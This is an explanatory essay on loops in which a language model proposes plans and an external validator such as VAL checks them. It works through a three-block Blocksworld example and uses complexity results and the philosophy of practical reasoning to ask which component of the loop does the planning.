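# Where the planning happens when a language model proposes plans and an external checker tests them

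## The loop of proposing and checking, and the dispute over it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Since the early 1970s its main tool has been the classical planner, a program that takes an exact description of the available actions and searches systematically through their combinations. With large language models, the neural networks behind modern chatbots, a user can instead describe the task in English and ask for a plan. The model answers quickly and the plan usually reads well, but on longer problems it often does not work.

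A common remedy is to test the model's plans with an external program and have the model try again when a plan fails. In this *loop*, the *proposer*, here a language model, writes a candidate plan, and the *verifier*, an external program or simulator, decides whether the plan reaches the goal. The loop ends when a candidate passes or a budget runs out. Such loops solve problems on which the same models fail alone, but researchers disagree about which part of the loop does the planning.

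### A planning problem with three blocks

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, s_init, S_G, A, f⟩. S is a finite set of states of the world, s_init is the initial state, S_G is the set of goal states, and A is the set of actions. The function f takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A solution is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_N in which a₁ is possible in s_init, each later action is possible in the state produced by the one before it, and all the goal conditions hold after a_N.

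A state is a collection of facts, and each action has *preconditions* (facts that must hold before it can happen) and *effects* (facts that it makes true or false), so nobody writes out the states one by one. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971, and most researchers now write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has a domain file with the rules of the actions and a problem file with the objects, the initial state and the goal.

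Blocksworld is the field's standard toy domain, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. The table below lists the hand's four actions as Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) describe them in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
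|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | All three preconditions |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | All three preconditions |

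Now take three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions build it:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The whole problem has only 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, but it is still not quite trivial. Planning researchers call it the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research. It defeats any method that splits the goal into "A on B" and "B on C" and finishes one half before starting the other, because whichever half comes first has to be undone before the second can succeed. The six-step plan avoids this by interleaving the two halves. It frees A, puts B on C, and then puts A on B.

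Here is a plan that goes wrong:

1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

Step 3 of the plan is impossible because C was still on A when B went on top of C, which left A at the bottom of a pile of three. The plan looks fine on the page because it is short, mentions the right blocks, and builds the tower from the bottom up.

### One run of the loop

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) described a general design for such loops, which they named LLM-Modulo. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built it and measured its performance. The example below applies that design to the three-block problem, using invented candidate plans.

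The run begins with a prompt containing the rules of the four actions, the initial state, the goal and instructions for writing the answer, usually with a worked example. Suppose the model returns the four-step plan above. A *format critic* first tests whether a program can parse the text (a "critic" is any checking component in this design). If later critics need a special notation, a *reformulator*, often a language model in a second role, rewrites the plan in that notation.

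The correctness checks come next. For problems in PDDL, the critic can be VAL, a plan validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. Validating a plan like this one takes no search. The validator starts from the initial state, checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and repeats this for each later action until one fails or the plan ends. If no action fails, it compares the final state with the goal. Our candidate's first two actions pass, but the third requires the fact "A is clear", which is missing from the state, so VAL rejects the plan. A simulator can do the same job by carrying out the actions and observing the results, although, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, someone has to write the simulator too.

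The rejection goes to a *controller*, which gathers the criticisms from all the critics and composes a *backprompt*, the message that returns the verifier's verdict or criticism to the language model before its next attempt. In the version that Gundawar and colleagues built, the backprompt repeats the original prompt, adds the failed candidate and lists what was wrong with it. In the three-block case it would point to step 3 and the missing fact. (A backprompt can also contain much less, down to a bare "try again", or much more, up to a suggested repair, and that choice affects how much of the work the verifier does.)

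Suppose the model now proposes to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack A on B. VAL can execute every action in this plan, but B ends up on the table and the goal requires it to be on C. This is a different kind of failure, an unmet goal condition, and it produces a different backprompt. If the third candidate is the six-step plan, it passes every check, and the loop stops and returns it to the user. If no candidate passes, the loop stops at a fixed limit, which was ten iterations for Gundawar and colleagues and fifteen rounds of feedback in the earlier experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues.

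Real runs are less direct than this. Valmeekam and colleagues printed a transcript in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, repeats the mistake of the four-step plan at several different points. The problem has four blocks, with the yellow block on the red, the red on the orange and the orange on the blue. In its first plan, GPT-4 tried to lift the red block from under the yellow one. After VAL reported the missing fact, GPT-4 moved the yellow block out of the way in its second plan, but then put the orange block on the red one and tried to pick up the red. A little later, three plans in a row failed at step nine because each included picking up the yellow block just after putting something on it.

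### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that fails in its model of the world. The loop outputs only plans the verifier has accepted, so a sound verifier makes the whole loop sound, however bad the proposer is. Any plan that came out would still be correct even if the language model were replaced with a program that strings actions together at random. This guarantee depends only on the critics that check correctness. The design of Kambhampati and colleagues also includes critics of style and preference, and they are willing to use language models for those.

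The validator checks a plan only against its model of the world, so a mistake in that model can let a bad plan pass. Suppose the domain file omits the rule that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up. The bad four-step plan now passes. The hand takes A from under C and stacks it on B, and both goal facts are true. But nothing has removed the fact that C sits on A, so the three blocks end up resting on one another in a ring. The validator has made no logical error in accepting this plan. The source of the rules therefore matters. Kambhampati and colleagues would use language models to help draft them, but want human experts to correct the draft before any verifier relies on it.

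A loop is *complete* if it will eventually find a plan whenever one exists. The verifier can't guarantee this, because it only checks the plans it receives. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) treats the model as assigning each possible plan a probability, given the state; these probabilities make up the *proposal distribution*. If every possible plan had a fixed, nonzero chance of being proposed on each attempt, a loop with unlimited attempts would eventually find a working one. But if the model never produces the six-step plan or any longer equivalent, the loop will keep correctly rejecting candidates forever.

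The loop does worse in practice than in the limit case, partly because of the budget and partly because of how people run the models. Gundawar and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. At that setting a model should give the same answer to the same prompt, so the loop can get a different plan only by changing the prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest a controller that deliberately varies the prompts so that the model proposes a wider range of plans, which would bring the loop closer to completeness.

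An experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues shows how much the loop depends on the proposer. They took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed at its first attempt and gave it up to fifteen rounds of feedback from VAL; it solved 41. They did the same with 50 failed problems from "Mystery Blocksworld", which is Blocksworld with misleading names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". It solved 5. The two domains are the same to a classical planner and to VAL, so the difference came from the model's ability to propose plausible candidates. In one Mystery transcript, GPT-4 proposed six failing plans, then repeatedly replied that the goal was impossible, while VAL reported each time that the goal condition was still unmet. The problem has a four-step solution. These scores come from a 2023 model and are little guide to how a current one would perform, but the dependence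 on the proposer is part of the loop's design.

The same pattern appears on more realistic tasks. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with budgets and house rules, Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 8.3% of requests with a single prompt and 23.9% with ten iterations of the loop. Every itinerary the loop returned had passed all the critics, but it returned none for roughly three requests in four.

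### Pipelines in which the model only translates

LLM+P, a system by Liu and colleagues, also joins a language model to a symbolic program and is easy to confuse with the loop, but its language model does not propose plans. The model reads a problem in English and writes the PDDL problem file, while a human expert supplies the domain file beforehand. The classical planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan, and the model translates the result back into English. Given the three-block puzzle, the model would write down that C is on A and that the goal is A on B on C, and the planner would choose the moves.

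*PDDLCoder* (2026) calls models that write action sequences "LLM-Planners" and models that write the formal problem "LLM-Formalizers". *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) notes that formalizing separates understanding what the user wants from solving the problem once it is properly stated. Most classical planners are both sound and complete, so a formalizer paired with one gets both guarantees for the problem as written. The remaining risk is that the model translates the problem incorrectly. When GPT-4 wrote a Blocksworld problem file without an example, it invented a fact called "empty" and left out the fact that the bottom block stood on the table. With one example in the prompt, LLM+P solved 90% of the 20 Blocksworld tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, while GPT-4 planning directly, also with an example, solved 30%. Without the example, LLM+P solved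 no tasks in any of their seven domains.

Translation into PDDL can also fail on large problems. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, point out that benchmark descriptions often match the PDDL almost line by line, which makes formalizers look more capable than they are. They wrote short descriptions that expand into very large PDDL files and found that formalizers sometimes fail on them. To address this, they have the model write a program that generates the file.

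Some of these pipelines also include feedback. The system in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a planner's feedback to repair the model's problem file before Fast Downward searches for the plan. The two arrangements therefore differ in what is revised, not in whether they involve back-and-forth with a symbolic program. In the loop, the plan itself is revised, and no component other than the model needs to be able to produce one. The pipeline revises the problem statement, while a solver searches for the plan. Nobody disputes where that search happens, and Valmeekam and colleagues remark that such systems provide no insight into the models' own planning abilities.

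Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical solver, which offers guarantees, may be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. They defend the loop on the grounds that solvers accept only problems that fit their formal language, and can fail at the search even then, whereas critics are easier to write and combine. For example, one critic can check a budget and another the flight times, even if neither can draw up an itinerary.

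### The two claims

One view is that the loop can plan only because it includes a verifier. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) describes the model's output as potential answers that external verifiers still need to check, and Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot plan on their own. On this view, the model only guesses, and a guess becomes a plan once a verifier confirms that it works.

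On the opposing view, most of the search happens when the model proposes plans. Arbitrary sequences of actions almost never work, so a model that proposes a working plan within a few attempts must already have passed over nearly all the failures. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) similarly uses a model's suggestions to shrink the space that a classical planner has to explore. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) go further in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, reporting that language models can produce long plans without external feedback when given the right prompting.

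## What would make a component the planner

The two sides agree about what happens in a run of the loop, but not about which job in it counts as planning. The planner could be whatever composes the plan, whatever picks it from the alternatives, whatever works out that these actions would serve this goal, or whatever establishes that they will succeed. A person planning a trip usually does a bit of all four, so people have never had to distinguish them in ordinary speech, but in the loop different components do these jobs.

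### Four tests, and perhaps a fifth

A component passes the *production test* for planning if it composes the complete sequence of actions that the loop returns. Composing means putting the sequence together for the first time, so a printer that copies a finished plan doesn't pass.

Under the *search test*, the planner is the component that rules out the alternative plans. With three blocks, one can write 18 actions: three ways to pick up, three to put down, six to stack and six to unstack. There are therefore 18⁶ (about 34 million) sequences of six actions, and only one of them builds the tower with A on B and B on C. A component searches to the extent that it is responsible for the loop returning that sequence rather than any other. This counts as search whether the component generates and rejects the alternatives or never generates them.

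A component passes the *inference test* for planning if it performs *means-end inference*, which is reasoning from a goal to an action because the action would bring about the goal. A component that arrives at suitable actions for some other reason doesn't pass.

Under the *warrant test*, a component plans if it shows that the plan will work, which gives anyone relying on the plan reason to expect success. A validator shows this within its model of the world.

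A possible fifth test is the *settling test*, under which a component plans if its operation makes one candidate the plan to be carried out and so ends the search for a plan.

### Reasoning back from the goal

Most of these jobs appear in Aristotle's account of deliberation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He holds that people deliberate about means, never about ends. A doctor, for example, takes healing as his end and considers what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do himself. He then carries out the steps in the reverse of the order in which he found them.

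The three-block problem, where C starts on top of A, shows how this goes. A has to end up on B, so the hand must at some point be holding A. To pick A up, the hand needs A to be clear. C is on A, so C has to come off, and nothing prevents the hand from unstacking C right now. The reasoning stops there, at what will be the first action of the plan. (A similar chain, starting from "B on C", supplies the middle of the plan.)

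This procedure passes the inference test at every step, since each action is included for what it makes possible. It also involves search. Aristotle has the deliberator look for the easiest and best means when several would serve, and give up a line of thought that requires something impossible, such as money that nobody can raise. The procedure ends in settling, because people stop inquiring how to act once they have traced the matter back to something in their own power.

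On this account, deliberation doesn't include proof. People deliberate about matters that usually go a certain way but whose outcome in a particular case is unclear, such as medical treatment or making money. They deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation is less exactly worked out. Nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet.

Aristotle also comes close to the complaint that a language model merely guesses. He says good deliberation is not "skill in conjecture", since conjecture is quick and involves no reasoning. He also says that reaching the right action through a false premise is not good deliberation, so how someone reached a correct answer matters. A model that names the right six steps at once might therefore fail to count as deliberating well, but only if it did nothing like reasoning to produce them. Finding out whether actual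 models infer or retrieve their answers takes experiments.

Aristotle gave few rules for reasoning of this kind when several means would work. The philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed some in 1966, and *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) sets them out. Just as the rules of ordinary logic never lead from truths to a falsehood, Kenny wanted rules that never lead from a plan that will satisfy a person's desires to one that won't. His rules apply to what he called *fiats*, which specify how things are to be. If p is the statement "the door is shut", then p! is the fiat "let the door be shut".

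Kenny's *logic of satisfactoriness* is ordinary logic in a mirror:

If q follows from p and the facts r, s and t, then we may infer p! from q! and those facts.

Let q be "A is on B and B is on C", and let p be "the hand carries out the six steps". The facts are the rules of Blocksworld and the starting position. Since q follows from p and those facts, anyone who wants the tower may infer that the six steps are to be carried out. The plan only has to suffice for the goal, so a ten-step plan that also built the tower would be just as permissible. Small defends this by arguing that people adopt merely sufficient means all the time. A hungry person who eats a sandwich acts reasonably even though other food would also have satisfied their hunger.

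VAL checks the step from p to q when it runs a plan forward from the starting position. The validator goes from the plan to the goal, while someone who draws the practical inference goes from the goal to the plan, but both rely on the same connection between them. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* did much to revive the subject, made the general point against Kenny. If certain substances in the soil produce spectacular plant growth, a theorist who learns that they are there can predict the growth, and a gardener who wants the growth can decide to add them. Both use the same considerations for different purposes. Small compares the two kinds of inference to travelling the road between Thebes and Athens in opposite directions.

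For a planner, though, getting from the goal to a plan is much harder than checking that a plan reaches the goal. Checking the six-step plan takes six steps of simulation. Kenny's rule permits every plan that works, regardless of where it came from, but gives no help in finding one. A valid inference from the goal to the plan can therefore exist without anyone having drawn it, and the inference test requires that someone has.

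Two of Anscombe's objections to Kenny also bear on verifiers. The first is that his logic excludes inferences to means that are necessary but not sufficient. C has to come off A before the tower can stand, but taking C off doesn't by itself produce the tower, so Kenny's rule doesn't allow the inference from the goal to unstacking C, even though Aristotle's deliberator takes just that kind of step. The second is that the logic allows pointless additions: if the six steps suffice, so do the six steps plus repainting the table. VAL would likewise accept a plan that first picks B up and puts it down again ten times, because a test of sufficiency shows that a plan will work, not that each step is there for a reason.

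### Proposing, justifying and adopting

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent architecture that gives several of these jobs to separate components. A *means-end reasoner* proposes options. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the options might be going to the library and going to the bookstore. A *filter* then discards options that don't fit with what the agent already plans to do. For instance, if she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay cash for the book. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options and produces an intention.

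This is much like the loop of proposer and verifier, except that here the proposer is the component that reasons from ends to means. Proposing therefore isn't the same as guessing, but it doesn't follow that a language model acting as the proposer reasons this way.

The filter also differs from a verifier because it tests whether an option is compatible with the agent's existing plans, and an option can pass that test and still achieve nothing. Bratman and colleagues accept filters that are "leaky" and let some incompatible options through, or "clogged" and block some compatible ones. The filter is meant to save the agent time, so it must take little time compared with the deliberation it spares her. No component in the architecture has to prove that a plan will succeed, yet Bratman and colleagues present the architecture as a system by which an agent forms, fills in, revises and executes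 plans.

The warrant test has its philosophical roots in Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification". According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, Reichenbach wanted to separate the actual development of scientific theories from their rational reconstruction. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream without weakening the evidence for it. In the loop, the model's proposal would belong to discovery and the validator's check to justification. Someone who cares only about justification can ignore how the model came up with the plan. The distinction separates the two activities, but calling one of them "planning" and the other a preliminary requires a further argument.

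Whether settling on a plan counts as planning is harder to say. Bratman and colleagues reserve the word "plan" for plans that an agent has actually adopted, as distinct from the recipes in her "plan library", which are beliefs about which actions are useful for which effects. If that usage is right, a sequence of actions submitted to VAL isn't yet a plan, even if it works. But Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, lists planning, selecting, committing to and executing actions as separate concerns of practical reasoning, which suggests that commitment comes after planning.

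Settling on a plan does seem to be a separate job. In *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, Aune points out that when several means would reach an end, the premises about the end and the means don't normally entail a choice among them. He calls choices "logically free acts", which others can still judge to be reasonable or rash. In the loop, a stopping rule replaces this act. The loop returns the first candidate that passes, even if the next one would be shorter. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) distinguishes inferences to a necessary means, to the best means and to a means that is good enough. The stopping rule fits the last kind.

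The programmer chose that rule before the run began, and the user still has to decide whether to carry out the plan. Much of the settling therefore happens outside the loop. Who settles on a plan also seems a poor guide to who did the planning in ordinary cases. A town council that approves an architect's drawings has settled on them, but the architect still designed the building.

### A typist, an oracle and a table

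Three imaginary proposers make the tests easier to compare than real language models would, because it is unclear how real models arrive at their proposals. Each imaginary proposer works with a verifier that accepts every working plan and rejects every failing one.

The first example is a typist who writes down six actions, each picked at random from the 18 block actions, and hands the page to the verifier. The typist learns nothing from rejections. On average, it takes about 34 million pages to get one that passes, or roughly thirteen months at a page a second. But given unlimited time, the typist and verifier together are sound and complete for this problem, as a good classical planner is.

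The typist passes the production test because the typist composed the plan. But the typist never looked at the goal, which seems a good reason to distrust that test. The verifier passes the search test, because it discarded all the failures while the typist's choices ruled nothing out. It also passes the warrant test. Neither component infers an action from the goal. The typist doesn't reason at all, and the verifier only works out the consequences of actions the typist has already written.

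Suppose the typist happens to write the six steps on the first page. Neither the verifier nor anything else has rejected any alternatives, so neither component passes the search test on this run. The typist got the steps right by luck, which no one would call planning.

If an oracle whose first proposal is always right replaces the typist, the verifier still checks every plan but never rejects one. Replacing the verifier with one that accepts everything would not change the plans that come out. By the search test, the oracle does the planning, because it alone explains why the loop returns working plans. Some readers will object that searching means going through alternatives, which the oracle may not do. If it doesn't, no component searches in this stricter sense.

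The description also doesn't settle whether the oracle passes the inference test, because it specifies what the oracle proposes but not how the oracle arrives at it. The oracle might reason back from the goal instantly, or it might consult a crystal ball that is always correct for unknown reasons. Both would produce the same plans, so we can't tell from the plans alone whether the oracle infers anything.

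For a user who knows nothing about the oracle, the warrant for a plan still comes from the verifier. The rubber stamp would return the same plans without giving anyone a reason to trust them. But a user who has seen the oracle succeed ten thousand times already has good grounds to expect the next plan to work, so much of the warrant comes from the oracle's record, and the verifier adds a little certainty.

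The last proposer is a lookup table. Somebody has worked out a plan for every possible problem in advance and stored it, and at run time the table finds the entry that matches the given start and goal. This is feasible for three blocks, which can stand on the table in only 13 arrangements, so 169 entries cover every pair of start and goal. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements and roughly 3.5 quadrillion pairs. Reliable success with ten blocks would therefore be a reason to doubt that a proposer stored each plan separately, but success with three blocks would not.

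At run time, the table only looks up the matching problem and returns the plan stored with it. It doesn't compose a plan or search for one that works. If anyone reasoned from the goal to the actions, it was whoever filled the table, so the planning seems to have happened before run time. The verifier can still check the plan, but it may only be repeating a check that someone made before storing it.

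Retrieval can come close to planning, however. The agent described by Bratman and colleagues draws on a library of recipes while reasoning about means, and people do something similar when they take their usual train. Anscombe thought it would be "quite absurd" to read Aristotle's steps as a record of what goes through people's minds. Small explains that, on her view, the steps show an order of means and ends in the intentional action itself, which the agent knows without having recited it. The commuter knows that she is walking to the station to catch the train, and catching the train to get to work. The lookup table contains the right actions in the right order, but nothing in its description suggests that it relates them to the goal in this way.

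| Test | Random typist | Oracle | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Typist | Oracle | Whoever filled the table |
| Search | Verifier, except on a lucky first page | Oracle, or nobody if search means going through alternatives | Whoever filled the table |
| Inference | Neither component | Depends on how the oracle works | Whoever filled the table, if they reasoned |
| Warrant | Verifier | Verifier, and the oracle's record if the user knows it | Verifier, and any earlier check |
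| Settling | Stopping rule, once the verifier accepts | Stopping rule, once the verifier accepts | Stopping rule, once the verifier accepts |

In the typist example, three of the tests give different answers about who the planner is: the typist, the verifier and nobody. The two sides of the dispute also rely on different tests. Those who say that the loop plans only because of its verifier are mostly talking about warrant. Those who say that the model's guesses contribute most are talking about search. Both could be right about the same loop. They contradict each other only if each side adds that its own test decides which component is the planner.

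### Whether one test matters more than the others

The best argument for warrant starts from the typist's 34 million pages. One of them contains the plan that builds the tower, but it looks much like the others, so nobody has more reason to act on it than on any other page until a check picks it out. According to the argument, a plan is something a person can act on with reason to expect success, so an unchecked guess isn't yet a plan, much as a lucky true belief isn't yet knowledge. This also explains why it feels wrong to credit the typist with planning.

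The argument is weaker when an oracle replaces the typist, because the oracle produces only one page, and that page is a correct plan. Checking it gives the user a reason for confidence, but the oracle would have produced the same plan without the check. People also talk naturally of bad plans and of plans that failed. The four-step plan that leaves A stuck at the bottom of the pile is a bad plan, and VAL's rejection shows that it is bad. If warrant were part of what makes something a plan, the rejection would instead show that there had never been a plan.

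Even if a guess becomes a plan only once it has been checked, the checker need not be the planner. A couple isn't married until the registrar signs, but signing doesn't make the registrar one of the spouses. Concluding that the checker plans requires the further premise that whatever supplies the last necessary ingredient deserves credit for the whole.

A defender of warrant as the test can require reasonable grounds instead of a guarantee. That requirement is more plausible, but the verifier would no longer always count as the planner, because grounds come in degrees and from many sources, including a proposer's track record.

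The case for inference is that people plan without proving that their plans work. Bratman and colleagues give the example of Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Someone has reported a faulty video display. Rosie believes that picture tubes burn out regularly, assumes that this is the cause, and sets off with a replacement tube. In one version, she arrives to find that someone has merely turned the contrast down. Her plan rested on an unchecked, false assumption, but it was still a plan, because she had reasoned from the goal of a working display to a new tube as the means.

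Plans in ordinary life are also often incomplete. A person can decide to pick up a book at the bookstore and leave open which route to take and which card to pay with. VAL would reject such a plan, or more likely fail to read it. Bratman and colleagues think that agents with limited time and knowledge should plan this way, because details about the far future are often not worth working out. If planning required proof, Aristotle's doctors and navigators, who were among his standard examples of people who deliberate, wouldn't be planning either. The inference test counts all these people as planners, and it excludes the lucky typist, who did nothing because of the goal.

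But the inference test doesn't fit some programs that the field has always called planners. One crude example starts from the initial position of the blocks, tries every possible action, then every possible action after each of those, and stops when it reaches the goal. It records the positions it has seen so that it never explores the same one twice. Bratman and colleagues describe AI's solutions to the planning problem as generally consisting of methods for searching the space of possible actions, which is what this program does. Yet it generates actions blindly and tests the results, so no step infers an action from the goal.

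One could reply that the program as a whole returns its six steps because they reach the goal, and that the inference test should require nothing more. But then the typist and the verifier together pass too, because they return the six steps for the same reason, though after thirteen months instead of a fraction of a second. So anyone who holds that planning is means-end inference has to accept either that blind search isn't planning or that a system can draw an inference that none of its parts draws.

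## The argument that the verifier does the planning

Support for crediting the verifier with the planning comes mostly from researchers who doubt that language models can plan, although they do not call the verifier a planner. Kambhampati and colleagues credit the critics only with the loop's soundness and say its completeness depends on the model. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which describes training a model on plans that VAL has accepted, summarizes earlier experiments as showing that a sound external verifier "drives the measured gains". This claim is about scores and does not establish which component finds the plans.

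Kambhampati's group comes closer to the stronger claim when writing about human prompters. In some studies, a user points out the flaws in a model's plan and asks again until the plan works. Valmeekam and colleagues think the humans do the actual planning in these cases. They compare the effect to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, adds that the human prompter essentially acts as an external verifier and critic. If these people are planning by verifying and criticizing, then an automatic verifier in the same position would seem to be planning too.

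The argument that the verifier does the planning is a reconstruction. Most of its premises come from Valmeekam and colleagues, but they don't draw its conclusion. They say that an automated verifier, prompting mechanically, is free of the Clever Hans problem. This seems right for a validator like VAL, which has no solution to give away in a hint, unlike a person who has already solved the puzzle.

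### The premises

The argument goes like this:

1. Planning is assembling knowledge of actions into an executable plan that takes care of the interactions between subgoals.
2. A language model alone does not do this reliably.
3. A language model in a loop with a sound verifier does.
4. When adding a part turns failure into success, the added part does the work.
5. So the verifier does the planning.

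The definition of planning comes from Kambhampati and colleagues, who distinguish assembling a plan from knowing the relevant actions and recipes. They think many reports of planning by language models confuse the two. A model can produce a good-looking wedding plan because many general recipes for weddings exist and nobody tests whether the steps interfere with each other. In the three-block problem, the prompt already contains the rules of the four actions, so all that remains is to assemble the plan.

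Another argument for the verifier is that, with a sound verifier and unlimited time, any proposer that can produce every candidate would be good enough, even the random typist. If almost anything can fill the proposer's role, the proposer may seem to contribute nothing in particular.

### What a validator works out

VAL's step-by-step check of a plan repeats one small calculation. If the action aᵢ is possible in the state sᵢ₋₁, the next state is:

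sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ without the facts that aᵢ makes false) together with the facts that aᵢ makes true.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) writes the same calculation as a chain of functions, Eff(a_N) ∘ … ∘ Eff(a₁), applied to the initial state. Each state follows from the one before, so the validator never has to choose between actions.

The verifier returns a verdict, sometimes with a diagnosis. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) ran VAL in a mode that also reports why a plan failed, such as an unsatisfied precondition or an unmet goal. The verifier in *SafeInferCom* (2026), a system for robot planning, labels each candidate plan as valid, safe but short of the goal, or unsafe, and reports the first failing step. Neither output includes a better action to try, although some critics do suggest repairs.

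Howey, Long and Fox, who wrote the plan validator VAL, treat validation as a separate problem from finding plans. Their 2004 paper *Validating plans with exogenous events* extends validation to plans that set off physical events outside the planner's control, and it expressly leaves plan generation aside.

VAL also keeps no record of earlier candidates, so its result for the tenth plan it checks would be the same if that plan had come first. Any record of earlier failures is in the backprompt, and the model can use or ignore it. The crude search program is very different, because it uses its record of visited positions to decide where to look next.

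One consequence is that the loop cannot show that a problem has no solution. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, regard recognizing such problems as an equally valid use of planning ability. A security analyst, for example, may want to certify that no plan of attack on a network exists. Suppose the goal in the three-block problem were A on B and B on A. The crude search program would run out of new positions after at most 22 and could report that the goal is unreachable. VAL would reject every plan it received, and the loop could report only that those plans had failed.

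The argument's definition of planning requires a plan that "takes care of" interactions between subgoals, which can mean detecting them or resolving them. In the invented run of the loop described earlier, VAL found that A wasn't clear when the hand reached for it, and later that B was still on the table at the end. Both times, it detected an interaction that the candidate had mishandled. The model resolved the interaction only when it wrote a plan that moves C to the table, puts B on C and then picks up A. No earlier text in the run contained that order of steps.

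If planning means resolving the interactions, the model did the planning in that run, however it arrived at the six steps. VAL did it only if detecting the interactions is enough, and on that definition planning no longer involves assembling anything. Kambhampati's slides list both generation and verification as planning techniques, and on that broader definition VAL does part of the planning.

### Checking a plan and finding one

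Checking plans and finding them are often contrasted by how hard each is for a computer. Validating a plan takes time polynomial in its length, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The standard result for finding plans is much worse. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A *complete* problem is one of the hardest in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

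Lecture slides from the University of Basel show how the hardness proof turns any program that runs on an idealized computer with polynomial memory into a planning problem. The state of the computer, the position of its read head and the symbol in each memory cell become facts. Each step the program can take becomes an action, and the goal is for the program to answer "yes". A plan exists exactly when the program would answer "yes", so a method that can decide whether plans exist can also predict the result of any such program.

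The usual comparison is a little unfair, however, because it measures validation against the length of the plan but the existence question against the length of the problem description. A short description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a plan for 30 discs has more than a billion steps, and validating it takes correspondingly long. The problems in the Basel construction are hard because their plans can be very long. The computer has only one possible step in each situation, so a planner never has to choose an action. It can find the plan by running the program forward, which takes about as many steps as checking the plan afterwards.

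*Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* describes another gap, between knowing that a plan exists and producing it. The Tower of Hanoi illustrates this too. Deciding whether a plan exists is trivial because the puzzle is always solvable, but writing out the solution for 30 discs is not.

The comparison is fairer if it covers only plans short enough for a language model to write. If a plan's length is polynomial in the size of the problem, checking it is quick. Deciding whether a working plan of that length exists is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and can be as hard as any problem in NP. P, the class of problems that are quick to solve, lies within NP, and NP lies within PSPACE, as Helmert sets out in *AI Planning*. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than the other two, but nobody has proved it. If they are right,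 a quick validator doesn't in general provide a quick way to find plans.

These results concern the worst case over all problems that the planning language can express, and the best-known experiments with the loop use much easier problems. Valmeekam and colleagues point out in their 2024 study that whether a plan exists can be decided in polynomial time in Blocksworld and in Logistics, a domain of package deliveries. A Blocksworld plan is also easy to produce by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Kambhampati notes that the resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. On the three-block problem, this method gives the shortest plan, which has six steps. PSPACE-hardness therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's failures in Blocksworld.

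We also can't use complexity theory to determine which part of the loop does the planning. If the model writes each candidate quickly, VAL checks it quickly, and the loop stops after fifteen rounds, the whole loop is quick. On the usual assumptions, it must then fail on some hard problems, whichever component does the planning for the ones it solves.

### What GPT-4 achieved with VAL

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback from VAL on problems the model had failed, and their experiment is the classic evidence that a loop succeeds where the model alone fails. They tested it on the two versions of Blocksworld and on Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities.

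| Domain | Solved within 15 rounds | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
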